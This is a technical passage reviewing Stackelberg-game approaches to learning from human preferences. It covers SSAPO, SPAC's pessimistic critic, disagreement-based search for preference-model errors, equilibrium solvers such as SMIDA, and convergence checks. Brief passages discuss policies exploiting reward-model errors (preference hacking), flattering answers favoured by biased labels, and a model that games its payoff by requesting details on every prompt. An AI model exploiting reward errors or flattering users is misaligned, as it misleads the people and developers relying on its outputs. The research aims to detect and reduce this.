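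Step 4 of the published algorithm is meant to stop bad labels from dominating, but it doesn't. It divides each pair's weight among the six lines, requires the shares to add up to 1, and then weights the pair by their sum, so every pair gets a weight of 1 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The optional penalty that Chu and colleagues describe, which pulls each gap towards its worst-case value, would make a difference. Their public code should show what the experiments used. It should also show whether ε shifts gaps or probabilities, which is unclear because the straight lines they list approximate −log of a number between 0 and 1. If it shifts probabilities, an ε of 0.01 covers reversals in about 2 percent of pairs with a gap of 1.

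### Results from 2,000 seed preferences

Chu and colleagues took their prompts and seed labels from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons. They ran three rounds of self-annotation with Mistral-7B and two with Llama-3-8B. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations. Spread preference annotation (SPA) is an earlier method that also lets the model label new pairs but has no adversarial Follower.

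| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the seeds | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on the seeds | 20.61% | 18.04% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

SSAPO's gains on AlpacaEval are large, but Mistral's MT-Bench score is slightly lower with SSAPO than with either alternative. Chu and colleagues call the seed labels human, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels and also judges both benchmarks. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can learn GPT-4's preferences from few examples than that it can learn people's preferences.

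Most of the gain doesn't depend on the Follower. With ε set to zero, Mistral still reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.76 percent, about 11 points above DPO on the seeds. The Follower would account for the remaining 5 points or so, but other changes had effects of a similar size. Seven straight lines should approximate the loss better than six, but using them lowered the win rate from 23.20 to 19.05 percent, which Chu and colleagues attribute to an unstable solver. In a test of group sizes, the default of 100 gave only 13.70 percent. Without error bars, it's hard to tell a 5-point benefit from ordinary variation between runs.

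They also tested robustness directly by reversing a quarter of the seed labels. Mistral's length-controlled win rate fell from 26.90 to 19.70 percent and its raw win rate from 31.93 to 18.51 percent. Llama's length-controlled rate rose from 33.33 to 43.74 percent. Chu and colleagues suggest that the noise kept Llama from overfitting to the seeds, but the 10-point gain could also mean that results vary a lot from run to run. No other method faced the same reversed labels, so we can't tell from this test whether the Follower helped. If the gaps are around 1, the reversals amount to a shift of 0.5, which is 50 times the recommended ε.

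### Pessimism about responses nobody compared

Training on accurate labels can still produce a bad policy if the labels cover too few responses. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a developer can't add to a fixed set of comparisons. A reward model may overrate responses outside the data, and the usual theoretical remedy is *pessimism*, or training on a deliberately low estimate of the reward. Earlier methods computed a lower bound for each response separately, which is impractical for large networks. The paper's method, SPAC, needs only a low estimate of the policy's average reward.

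The policy is the Leader, and the Follower is a critic that chooses a reward function f to minimise

E[f(x, y) − f(x, y')] + λ · loss(f)

Here y comes from the policy, y' comes from the reference policy or the dataset, and loss(f) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The first term pushes the critic to give the policy's responses low scores. The second keeps the critic consistent with the annotators' choices, more strictly when λ is larger.

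Suppose the data compare only B with C, and 75 of the 100 annotators prefer B. The reference policy gives the two equally often, and the current policy always gives B. The critic's best estimate of the share who prefer B is then 0.75 − 1/(2λ). At λ = 10 the estimate is 70 percent, and at λ = 2 it is 50 percent, which gives B no advantage over C. Collecting more comparisons doesn't shrink the discount of 1/(2λ) unless the developer also raises λ.

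If the policy starts to give a response D that nobody has compared with any other, the critic can lower D's score without fitting the data any worse. It therefore gives D the lowest score it can, and the policy learns to avoid D. A neural network critic can't do this as freely as a critic that stores a separate score for each response, because lowering D's score also lowers the scores of similar responses.

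Ji and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best one if the data cover the responses the best policy would give. Methods that simply trust the best-fitting reward model need data that cover the responses of every possible policy. The practical version replaces the critic with DPO's implied scores, so the developer trains only one model. Each round fits the comparisons and makes the model's own new responses less likely relative to those in the dataset. Ji and colleagues report competitive results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, though the leaderboard's tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning.

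SPAC protects against rewards that are wrong where data are sparse, but not against labels that are consistently wrong, because the critic has to fit those too. It also assumes that a single reward function explains people's choices, which rules out the cycle among A, B and C.

Formenti and colleagues point to later work by other researchers, *Mitigating preference hacking in policy optimization with pessimism* (2025), which applies pessimism to training that exploits errors in preference models. They also describe a related approach that trains several reward models and penalises responses whose reward is uncertain. *Helping or herding?* (2024) found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

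### Searching for disputed comparisons

Formenti and colleagues instead use disagreement between models to find errors that people could then correct. They focus on preference models, which may need more data than reward models. A reward model learns something about a response from every comparison that includes it, whereas an unrestricted preference model learns each pair separately. In a simplified setting where scores fit the true preferences, Formenti and colleagues show that the bound on the largest error is higher for the preference model than for the reward model, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of responses. With 20 responses and 95 percent confidence, their formulas give a bound about 2.7 times as high.

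Their game has the same order of moves as the SLHF game of Pásztor and colleagues, but the payoff is the variance of the probabilities that five preference models assign to the comparison. The Follower tries to raise this variance and the Leader tries to lower it, and both are subject to KL penalties. In one published example, the prompt contains a passage about S. Truett Cathy, the founder of a restaurant chain, and asks for the founder's name. The Leader gives the name, and the Follower adds that the "S." probably stands for Stephen, which the passage doesn't support.

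Disagreement among models is only a proxy for error. Of the 100 annotators, 60 prefer C to A. If five models estimate this share at 90, 80, 70, 40 and 20 percent, their variance is high even though their average is correct. If all five estimate it at 40 percent, their variance is zero even though each is off by 20 percentage points.

To test the proxy, Formenti and colleagues trained five models of 1.5 billion parameters on separate parts of UltraFeedback. They replaced the original labels with judgments from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the "oracle", and tested the five models on 37,614 new comparisons. The models' average prediction contradicted the oracle in 24.3 percent of all comparisons and in 40.6 percent of the tenth on which the models disagreed most. The area under the ROC curve was 0.670, which means that the models' predictions varied more on a randomly chosen error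 than on a randomly chosen correct prediction about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The tenth with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of all errors, and 8 percent of predictions were wrong even in the tenth on which the models disagreed least.

A simpler measure, how close the average prediction is to 50 percent, found errors better. Its area was 0.707, and 47.5 percent of the comparisons in its top tenth were errors. It wouldn't work as the payoff, though, because the Follower could maximize it by copying the Leader's response, which would make every model predict exactly 50 percent. A developer could still use the measure to choose which generated comparisons to send to annotators.

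### More flagged errors, fewer errors overall

Formenti and colleagues trained a Leader and a Follower on 2,000 prompts and compared them with an untrained pair on new prompts. They flagged comparisons whose variance was above a fixed threshold, set so that 10 percent of the untrained pair's comparisons were flagged. They then queried the oracle 11 times on each of 1,600 comparisons from each pair. An error is "clear" in the table if the oracle favoured one response more than 80 percent of the time.

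| Share of each pair's comparisons | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged and confirmed as errors | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Flagged and confirmed as clear errors | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All errors, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the yield of confirmed errors that disagreement had flagged. Flagging caught half of the trained pair's errors but only about an eighth of the untrained pair's. The untrained pair produced more errors overall, possibly because two copies of the same model often write answers of similar quality, and near-ties are easy to get wrong.

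Which pair is more useful depends on whether generating comparisons or having people judge them costs more. The untrained pair has to generate about 23 comparisons for each flagged error, and the trained pair about 10. But human judgment usually costs more than generating text, and the untrained pair yields more errors per judgment. About 44 of every 100 flagged comparisons from the untrained pair were errors, against 30 from the trained pair. Even 100 comparisons chosen at random from the untrained pair would contain about 34 errors. For clear errors, the gap between the flagged groups is smaller, about 26 per 100 against 22.

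The errors the trained pair finds might still be more valuable if a policy would exploit the same ones during training. Nobody has tested this or shown that correcting the errors improves the evaluator. Formenti and colleagues leave correction and retraining to future work. A useful experiment would use the same number of labels on flagged comparisons from each pair and on a random sample, then compare the retrained models.

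It's also unclear how much the Leader contributes to the search. A Follower that Formenti and colleagues trained against a fixed Leader met every explicit instruction in 28.3 percent of IFEval prompts, compared with 35.1 percent for one trained against a changing Leader. This suggests that a changing Leader discourages replies that cause disagreement by ignoring the prompt. The comparison didn't measure how many errors each Follower found.

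The Leader was also a competitive policy, although its training never rewarded it for being preferred. The oracle preferred the Leader's answers to those of an NLHF policy 54.9 percent of the time and to those of an SLHF Leader 50.7 percent of the time. Formenti and colleagues suggest that avoiding disagreement, together with the KL penalty, preserves the quality of the original model's answers. They didn't include that original model in the comparison, so the penalty alone might explain the result.

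### Errors that every model shares

The five preference models start from the same language model and learn from the same oracle. If the oracle consistently prefers longer answers, all five can learn this preference without disagreeing, and an evaluation by the oracle will count them as correct. Human annotators could cause the same problem if they share a bias or coordinate their answers.

Neither SGPO nor SPAC would fix such a bias. Suppose a tenth of the training pairs compare a flattering answer with a careful one, annotators always choose the flattering one, and the policy's gap on these pairs is 1. Correcting the labels would require a shift of 0.2, which is 20 times SGPO's recommended limit. Raising the limit to 0.2 wouldn't help if the gaps are unbounded, because SGPO would still choose the same policy as DPO. SPAC's critic could discount the preference for flattery somewhat, but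 it would discount well-founded preferences in the same way.

Finding a shared error requires a judgment from outside the group that shares it. A developer could ask people who didn't produce the training labels to judge a random sample of comparisons, including some on which all the models agree.

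## Computing an equilibrium and checking that training reached one

Even with accurate preference data, training may stop far from the intended equilibrium. How close it can get depends on how the algorithm handles the Follower's response.

### Five ways to solve the game

In the earlier scalar game, the Leader minimises J = (x − 1)²/2 + xy and the Follower minimises L = (y − x)²/2. This game is a useful test because its Stackelberg solution is known to be x = 1/3.

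The cheapest method, *two-timescale gradient steps*, gives each player its own learning rate and the Follower the larger one:

x ← x − η_L ∂J/∂x

y ← y − η_F ∂L/∂y

In the scalar game this ends at 1/2 however fast the Follower learns, because the Leader's gradient leaves out the effect of x on y. In a zero-sum game, the Follower's best response is the worst y for the Leader, so a small change in y from there doesn't affect the Leader's payoff and the missing term is zero. StackelbergGDA can therefore rely on a fast Follower, but iterative RLHF can't, because the reward model's loss isn't the opposite of the policy's objective.

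*Implicit differentiation* calculates the missing term from the Follower's second derivatives and finds 1/3 exactly. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that the method normally requires a strongly convex Follower problem. Training a policy by reinforcement learning isn't even convex, which seriously limits the method when the policy is the Follower.

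*Unrolling* approximates the same term by differentiating through the Follower's last K training steps. If each step halves the gap between y and x, the Leader settles at 1/(3 − 0.5^K), which is 0.40 for one step, 0.364 for two and 0.337 for five.

*Penalty methods* turn the two problems into one. They train x and y together to lower the Leader's cost plus λ times the amount by which the Follower falls short of its best response:

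J(x, y) + λ [L(x, y) − min over y' of L(x, y')]

The solution is x = 1/(3 − 1/λ), or 0.345 at λ = 10 and 0.334 at λ = 100. A finite λ shifts the Follower's choice slightly in the Leader's favour. At λ = 10, y is 0.310 instead of the best response of 0.345. The Leader's cost is then calculated as 0.322, but no commitment can bring it below 0.333 when the Follower best-responds. A developer should therefore recompute the Follower's best response before reporting the Leader's payoff. Even with an exact best response, the formulation assumes that the Follower breaks ties in the Leader's favour.

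Shen and colleagues prove that their method converges when the Follower is a reinforcement-learning policy. To keep the Follower's shortfall in value below δ, λ must grow in proportion to 1/δ. The number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to λ/ε, where ε is the accuracy of the solution, so cutting the allowed shortfall to a tenth takes about ten times as many iterations. They tested the method in simulations, including learning from human feedback.

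*Mirror descent* multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. Formenti and colleagues use it in an algorithm called SMIDA, short for Stackelberg mirror descent-ascent. For SLHF with a single prompt, the updates are:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_L τ_L) · π_ref(y)^(η_L τ_L) · exp(η_L r_t(y))

ω_{t+1}(y' | y) ∝ ω_t(y' | y)^(1 − η_F τ_F) · ω_ref(y' | y)^(η_F τ_F) · exp(−η_F p(y ≻ y'))

Here r_t(y) is the Leader's average vote against the current Follower plus the Follower's KL penalty. Each update mixes the current policy with its reference policy, then shifts probability towards responses with higher payoffs.

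| Method | Extra cost for a large model | What the convergence proofs assume |
|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale steps | Little beyond training two players | For StackelbergGDA, a payoff concave in the Leader's strategy and convex in the Follower's |
| Implicit differentiation | Solving equations that involve the Follower's Hessian | A strongly convex Follower problem |
| Unrolling | Storing K training steps of the Follower | Usually the same |
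| Penalty method of Shen and colleagues | An inner loop that finds a nearly best Follower | Finitely many states and actions, and a large enough λ |
| SMIDA | A stored probability for every response and reply | Finitely many responses, known payoffs and positive KL penalties |

### What the convergence theorems prove

When each player's policy is a table of probabilities, the SLHF objective is concave in the Leader's table and convex in the Follower's. Pásztor and colleagues cite standard results showing that the average of StackelbergGDA's successive policies then converges to the equilibrium, reaching an error of ε in on the order of 1/ε² gradient steps. But developers normally deploy the latest policy, which may keep circling even as the average converges.

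Stronger results about the last policy don't apply because they require the second derivative of the KL divergence to stay bounded. With respect to a probability π, that derivative is 1/π, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. Pásztor and colleagues instead write that the KL divergence isn't strongly convex in ordinary distance, but it is, because 1/π is never below 1. The Follower's penalty after each Leader response is also weighted by the probability of that response, so it almost vanishes when the response is rare.

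They left open whether mirror descent could give a guarantee for the last policy. Formenti and colleagues prove that SMIDA does so whenever

0 < η_L τ_L < η_F τ_F ≤ 1

The KL divergence from the equilibrium is then at most a constant times (1 − η_F τ_F)^t for the Follower and (1 − η_L τ_L)^t for the Leader, where t is the number of updates.

Taking logarithms of the Follower's update shows that the gap between log ω_t and log ω* shrinks by a factor of 1 − η_F τ_F at each step, apart from a constant that normalisation removes. The Leader's policy doesn't appear in this calculation. The Leader's rewards become accurate as the Follower converges, and the Leader's error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η_L τ_L.

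Small penalties make these factors very close to 1. The table applies the bounds to the 100 annotators, with η_L = 1, η_F = 2 and the same τ for both players. It shows how many updates guarantee a KL divergence below 0.01.

| τ | Follower's factor | Updates for the Follower | Leader's factor | Updates for the Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 27 | 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 411 | 0.99 | 917 |
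| 0.001 | 0.998 | About 5,300 | 0.999 | About 11,500 |

The policy's behaviour can settle in far fewer updates than the bound. At τ = 0.001, a Leader that starts with equal probabilities gives A more than 99 percent of the time after about 100 updates. Most of the remaining updates only bring the tiny probabilities of B and C to their exact values.

By the same argument, SMIDA converges even when the Follower is slower, but at the Follower's rate. If η_F τ_F = 1, the Follower reaches its exact best response in a single update. For a game small enough to fit in a table, a developer can use the closed-form solution.

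### Why the guarantees don't cover language models

A language model's probabilities depend on shared parameters. Pásztor and colleagues note that the objective may not be concave or convex in those parameters, even though it is in the probabilities. SMIDA also updates the reply to every possible response at each step, whereas a neural Follower trains only on responses the Leader gives. If the Leader rarely gives response A, the Follower may never learn to reply to it well.

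For DEEP-SMIDA, the neural version of SMIDA, Formenti and colleagues used learning rates of 0.000008 for the Leader and 0.00002 for the Follower, with τ = 0.0005. If these were SMIDA's step sizes, halving the bound on the Leader's error would take about 170 million updates, but training ran for only 500. The comparison is rough, because the optimiser rescales gradients and a small change in parameters can change probabilities a lot. Even so, it means that a developer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop training.

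Training was also often unstable, and the usual remedy of starting with small learning rates didn't fix it. Formenti and colleagues therefore started both players at the same rate and raised the Follower's to 2.5 times the Leader's over the first 50 updates. Each update used 4 prompts, 16 Leader responses and 64 Follower replies, and five preference models judged all 64 pairs. StackelbergGDA needs only one response and one reply per prompt, but its estimates are noisier.

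### Local equilibria and generative adversarial networks

Researchers worked on the same problem for *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which a generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) treat the generator as the first player and the discriminator as the second. Finding a global equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard in general, so they ask what counts as a good local solution.

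Most earlier work looked for a *local Nash equilibrium*, where neither player gains from a small change while the other stays put. Jin and colleagues argue that this ignores the order of moves. One of their examples is the payoff

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

which the Leader tries to lower by choosing x and the Follower tries to raise by choosing y. At x = y = 0, the Leader could lower the payoff by moving if y stayed at 0, since f would then be −x². So this isn't a local Nash equilibrium. But the Follower would respond with y = 2.5x, which makes the payoff 5.25x², and the Leader is better off staying at 0. Jin and colleagues call such a point *local minimax*. At a local minimax point, the Follower can't gain from a small change, and the Leader can't gain from one once the Follower has responded nearby.

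In the same example, whether training converges depends on the ratio of learning rates. If both players follow their gradients in small steps and the Follower learns κ times as fast as the Leader, they converge to (0, 0) only when κ is above 1. At κ = 1 they circle and slowly drift outwards, and below 1 they spiral away. More generally, Jin and colleagues prove that with an idealised, very fast Follower, the points where gradient training can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

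*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) recounts that every local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also local minimax, so the newer concept only adds solutions. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) defines a similar concept, the *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*, which a developer can check with derivatives. The second derivative of the Follower's payoff has to show a strict optimum, and so does the second derivative of the Leader's payoff once it includes the Follower's response. Jin and colleagues observe that this definition implicitly rules out games where the Follower's payoff doesn't curve in some directions. Large networks often have such flat directions, because different parameters can produce the same outputs.

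A local guarantee is also weak for a language model because it covers only small changes to the parameters, so a very different response could still do better. GANs resemble the game between a policy and a reward model more than they resemble SLHF, because a discriminator learns one rule for everything the generator produces, while SLHF's Follower writes a separate reply to each response.

### Checking a trained system

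The first test is to freeze the Leader and train a new Follower against it. If the new Follower wins clearly more votes than the old one, the old one wasn't a best response and the Leader's measured payoff was too high. The new Follower should start from a different model or explore more widely. Otherwise it could miss the same better responses as the old one. For example, if both start from a model that almost never produces C, both may fail to find that C beats A.

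This test doesn't check whether the Leader chose well. A Follower that answers response C with B passes, even though C is a poor choice for the Leader. To check the Leader, a developer can take several different responses to each prompt, search hard for the best reply to each, and see whether the Leader's usual response keeps the most votes. If another response regularly keeps more, the Leader is not choosing well. The 3-billion-parameter SLHF Leader showed signs of this problem in its comparison with Nash-MD-PG.

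Varying the step-size ratio κ can reveal instability. With separate tables, SMIDA reaches the same equilibrium whichever player is faster, so a large change in the final policy suggests that training hasn't converged or that the two roles interfere in a shared network. If the two players' scores rise and fall in turn, training may be circling. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs of Pásztor and colleagues, the SLHF Leader beat the starting model 71.9, 77.1, 73.6 and 72.0 percent of the time at κ = 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The Follower's rate rose from 73.0 to 81.8 percent over the same range. The Follower's steady rise looks like a real effect of κ, but the Leader's peak at κ = 3 could be ordinary variation, so each setting needs several runs.

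A judge that was not used in training tests whether the payoff was well chosen, rather than whether training converged. Training may find an equilibrium of a badly chosen game, in which case the model scores high with the training judge and low with the outside one. This may have happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered every prompt with a request for details. Testing for best responses under the original judge might not have caught the problem.

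A developer can also train one Follower against a fixed Leader and another against a Leader that keeps learning, then test both on the same responses. In theory, the best reply to a given response doesn't depend on the Leader's policy, so two fully trained Followers should do equally well. If the first does well against its own Leader but poorly on other responses, it has overfit to the responses its Leader usually gives.

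When Formenti and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on IFEval, the Follower trained with a moving Leader did better in eight of nine categories of instruction. Its lead was largest on instructions about how a response should begin or end, where it scored 58 percent and the other Follower scored 28 percent. It did worse only on instructions about upper and lower case, where it scored 22 percent and the other scored 34 percent. Such large differences suggest that at least one Follower was not a best response, although IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, not the disagreement that both Followers were trained to increase.

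### Testing the label

A paper with "Stackelberg" in its title may not use a method that looks for a Stackelberg equilibrium. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) gives a precise test for one, using two quantities. The *Follower's regret* is how much the Follower could gain by changing its response. The *Leader's regret* is how much the Leader could gain by changing its commitment, given that the Follower would then switch to its best response to the new commitment.

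The two-by-two game shows why the Follower has to respond again. Considering only fixed moves, the Leader's possible gains from switching are:

| Current outcome | Gain if the Follower stays put | Gain if the Follower responds again |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Left | None | 1 |
| Down-Right | 1 | None |

The middle column tests for a Nash equilibrium and picks Up-Left. The last column tests for a Stackelberg equilibrium and picks Down-Right.

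*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the wrong test for a Stackelberg equilibrium. In its setup, a Leader chooses instructions, and language models compete on them as Followers. Other models in the pool judge the answers, and the competitors train on the results. The paper describes its equilibrium as a point where the Leader can't improve its choice of instructions given the models' behaviour, and the models can't improve given the Leader's choice, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

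The algorithm doesn't anticipate the models' response either. The Leader uses EXP3, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards change. It raises the probability of instructions that have recently produced informative contests, which are hard enough to leave room for improvement and show a suitable gap between the two answers. EXP3's guarantee compares the Leader's total reward with that of the best single instruction, holding the sequence of rewards fixed. But other instructions would have trained the models differently and changed later rewards. Counting that effect would require Stackelberg regret, as in the work on strategic classification.

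Training lasted only eight rounds of 64 contests. In the mathematics run that Hahn and colleagues analyse, the Leader's choices stayed nearly uniform for the first five rounds and were still diverging at an increasing rate when training ended, so the run hadn't reached an equilibrium of either kind.

The method may still be useful if choosing instructions adaptively produces better models. Its best version beat Sparta Alignment, an earlier method that chooses instructions uniformly, by 2.1 to 7.4 percent on average across three pools of models, but that version also used a different training algorithm. With the same algorithm as Sparta, its average scores were 0.548 against Sparta's 0.524, 0.540 against 0.533, and 0.576 against 0.579. The two methods also pair opponents differently in this comparison, so the benefit of the adaptive Leader alone is probably small.

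Confusing the two conditions matters less for SLHF. Formenti and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, the Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium if the Follower's strategy is a plan with a reply to every response. Given the Follower's plan for the 100 annotators, the Leader can't do better than A, so both tests give the same result. The results can differ when the players' interests aren't exactly opposed, as with a policy and a reward model or a developer and annotators.

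Wang applies the stricter test to a controller, the Leader, that sets a quality target and a cost subsidy for an AI agent, which then decides how much context, prompting and tool use to employ. The Leader's regret in the real system is at most its regret in the simulator plus twice the simulator's largest error in the Leader's payoff. For example, a simulator regret of 0.01 and a largest error of 0.05 give a bound of 0.11. In 300 turns with real models, the controller cut token use by 17.4 percent without a statistically significant change in quality. Because the experiments didn't measure the regret or the simulator's error, Wang calls the result a promising operating point rather than a certified equilibrium.
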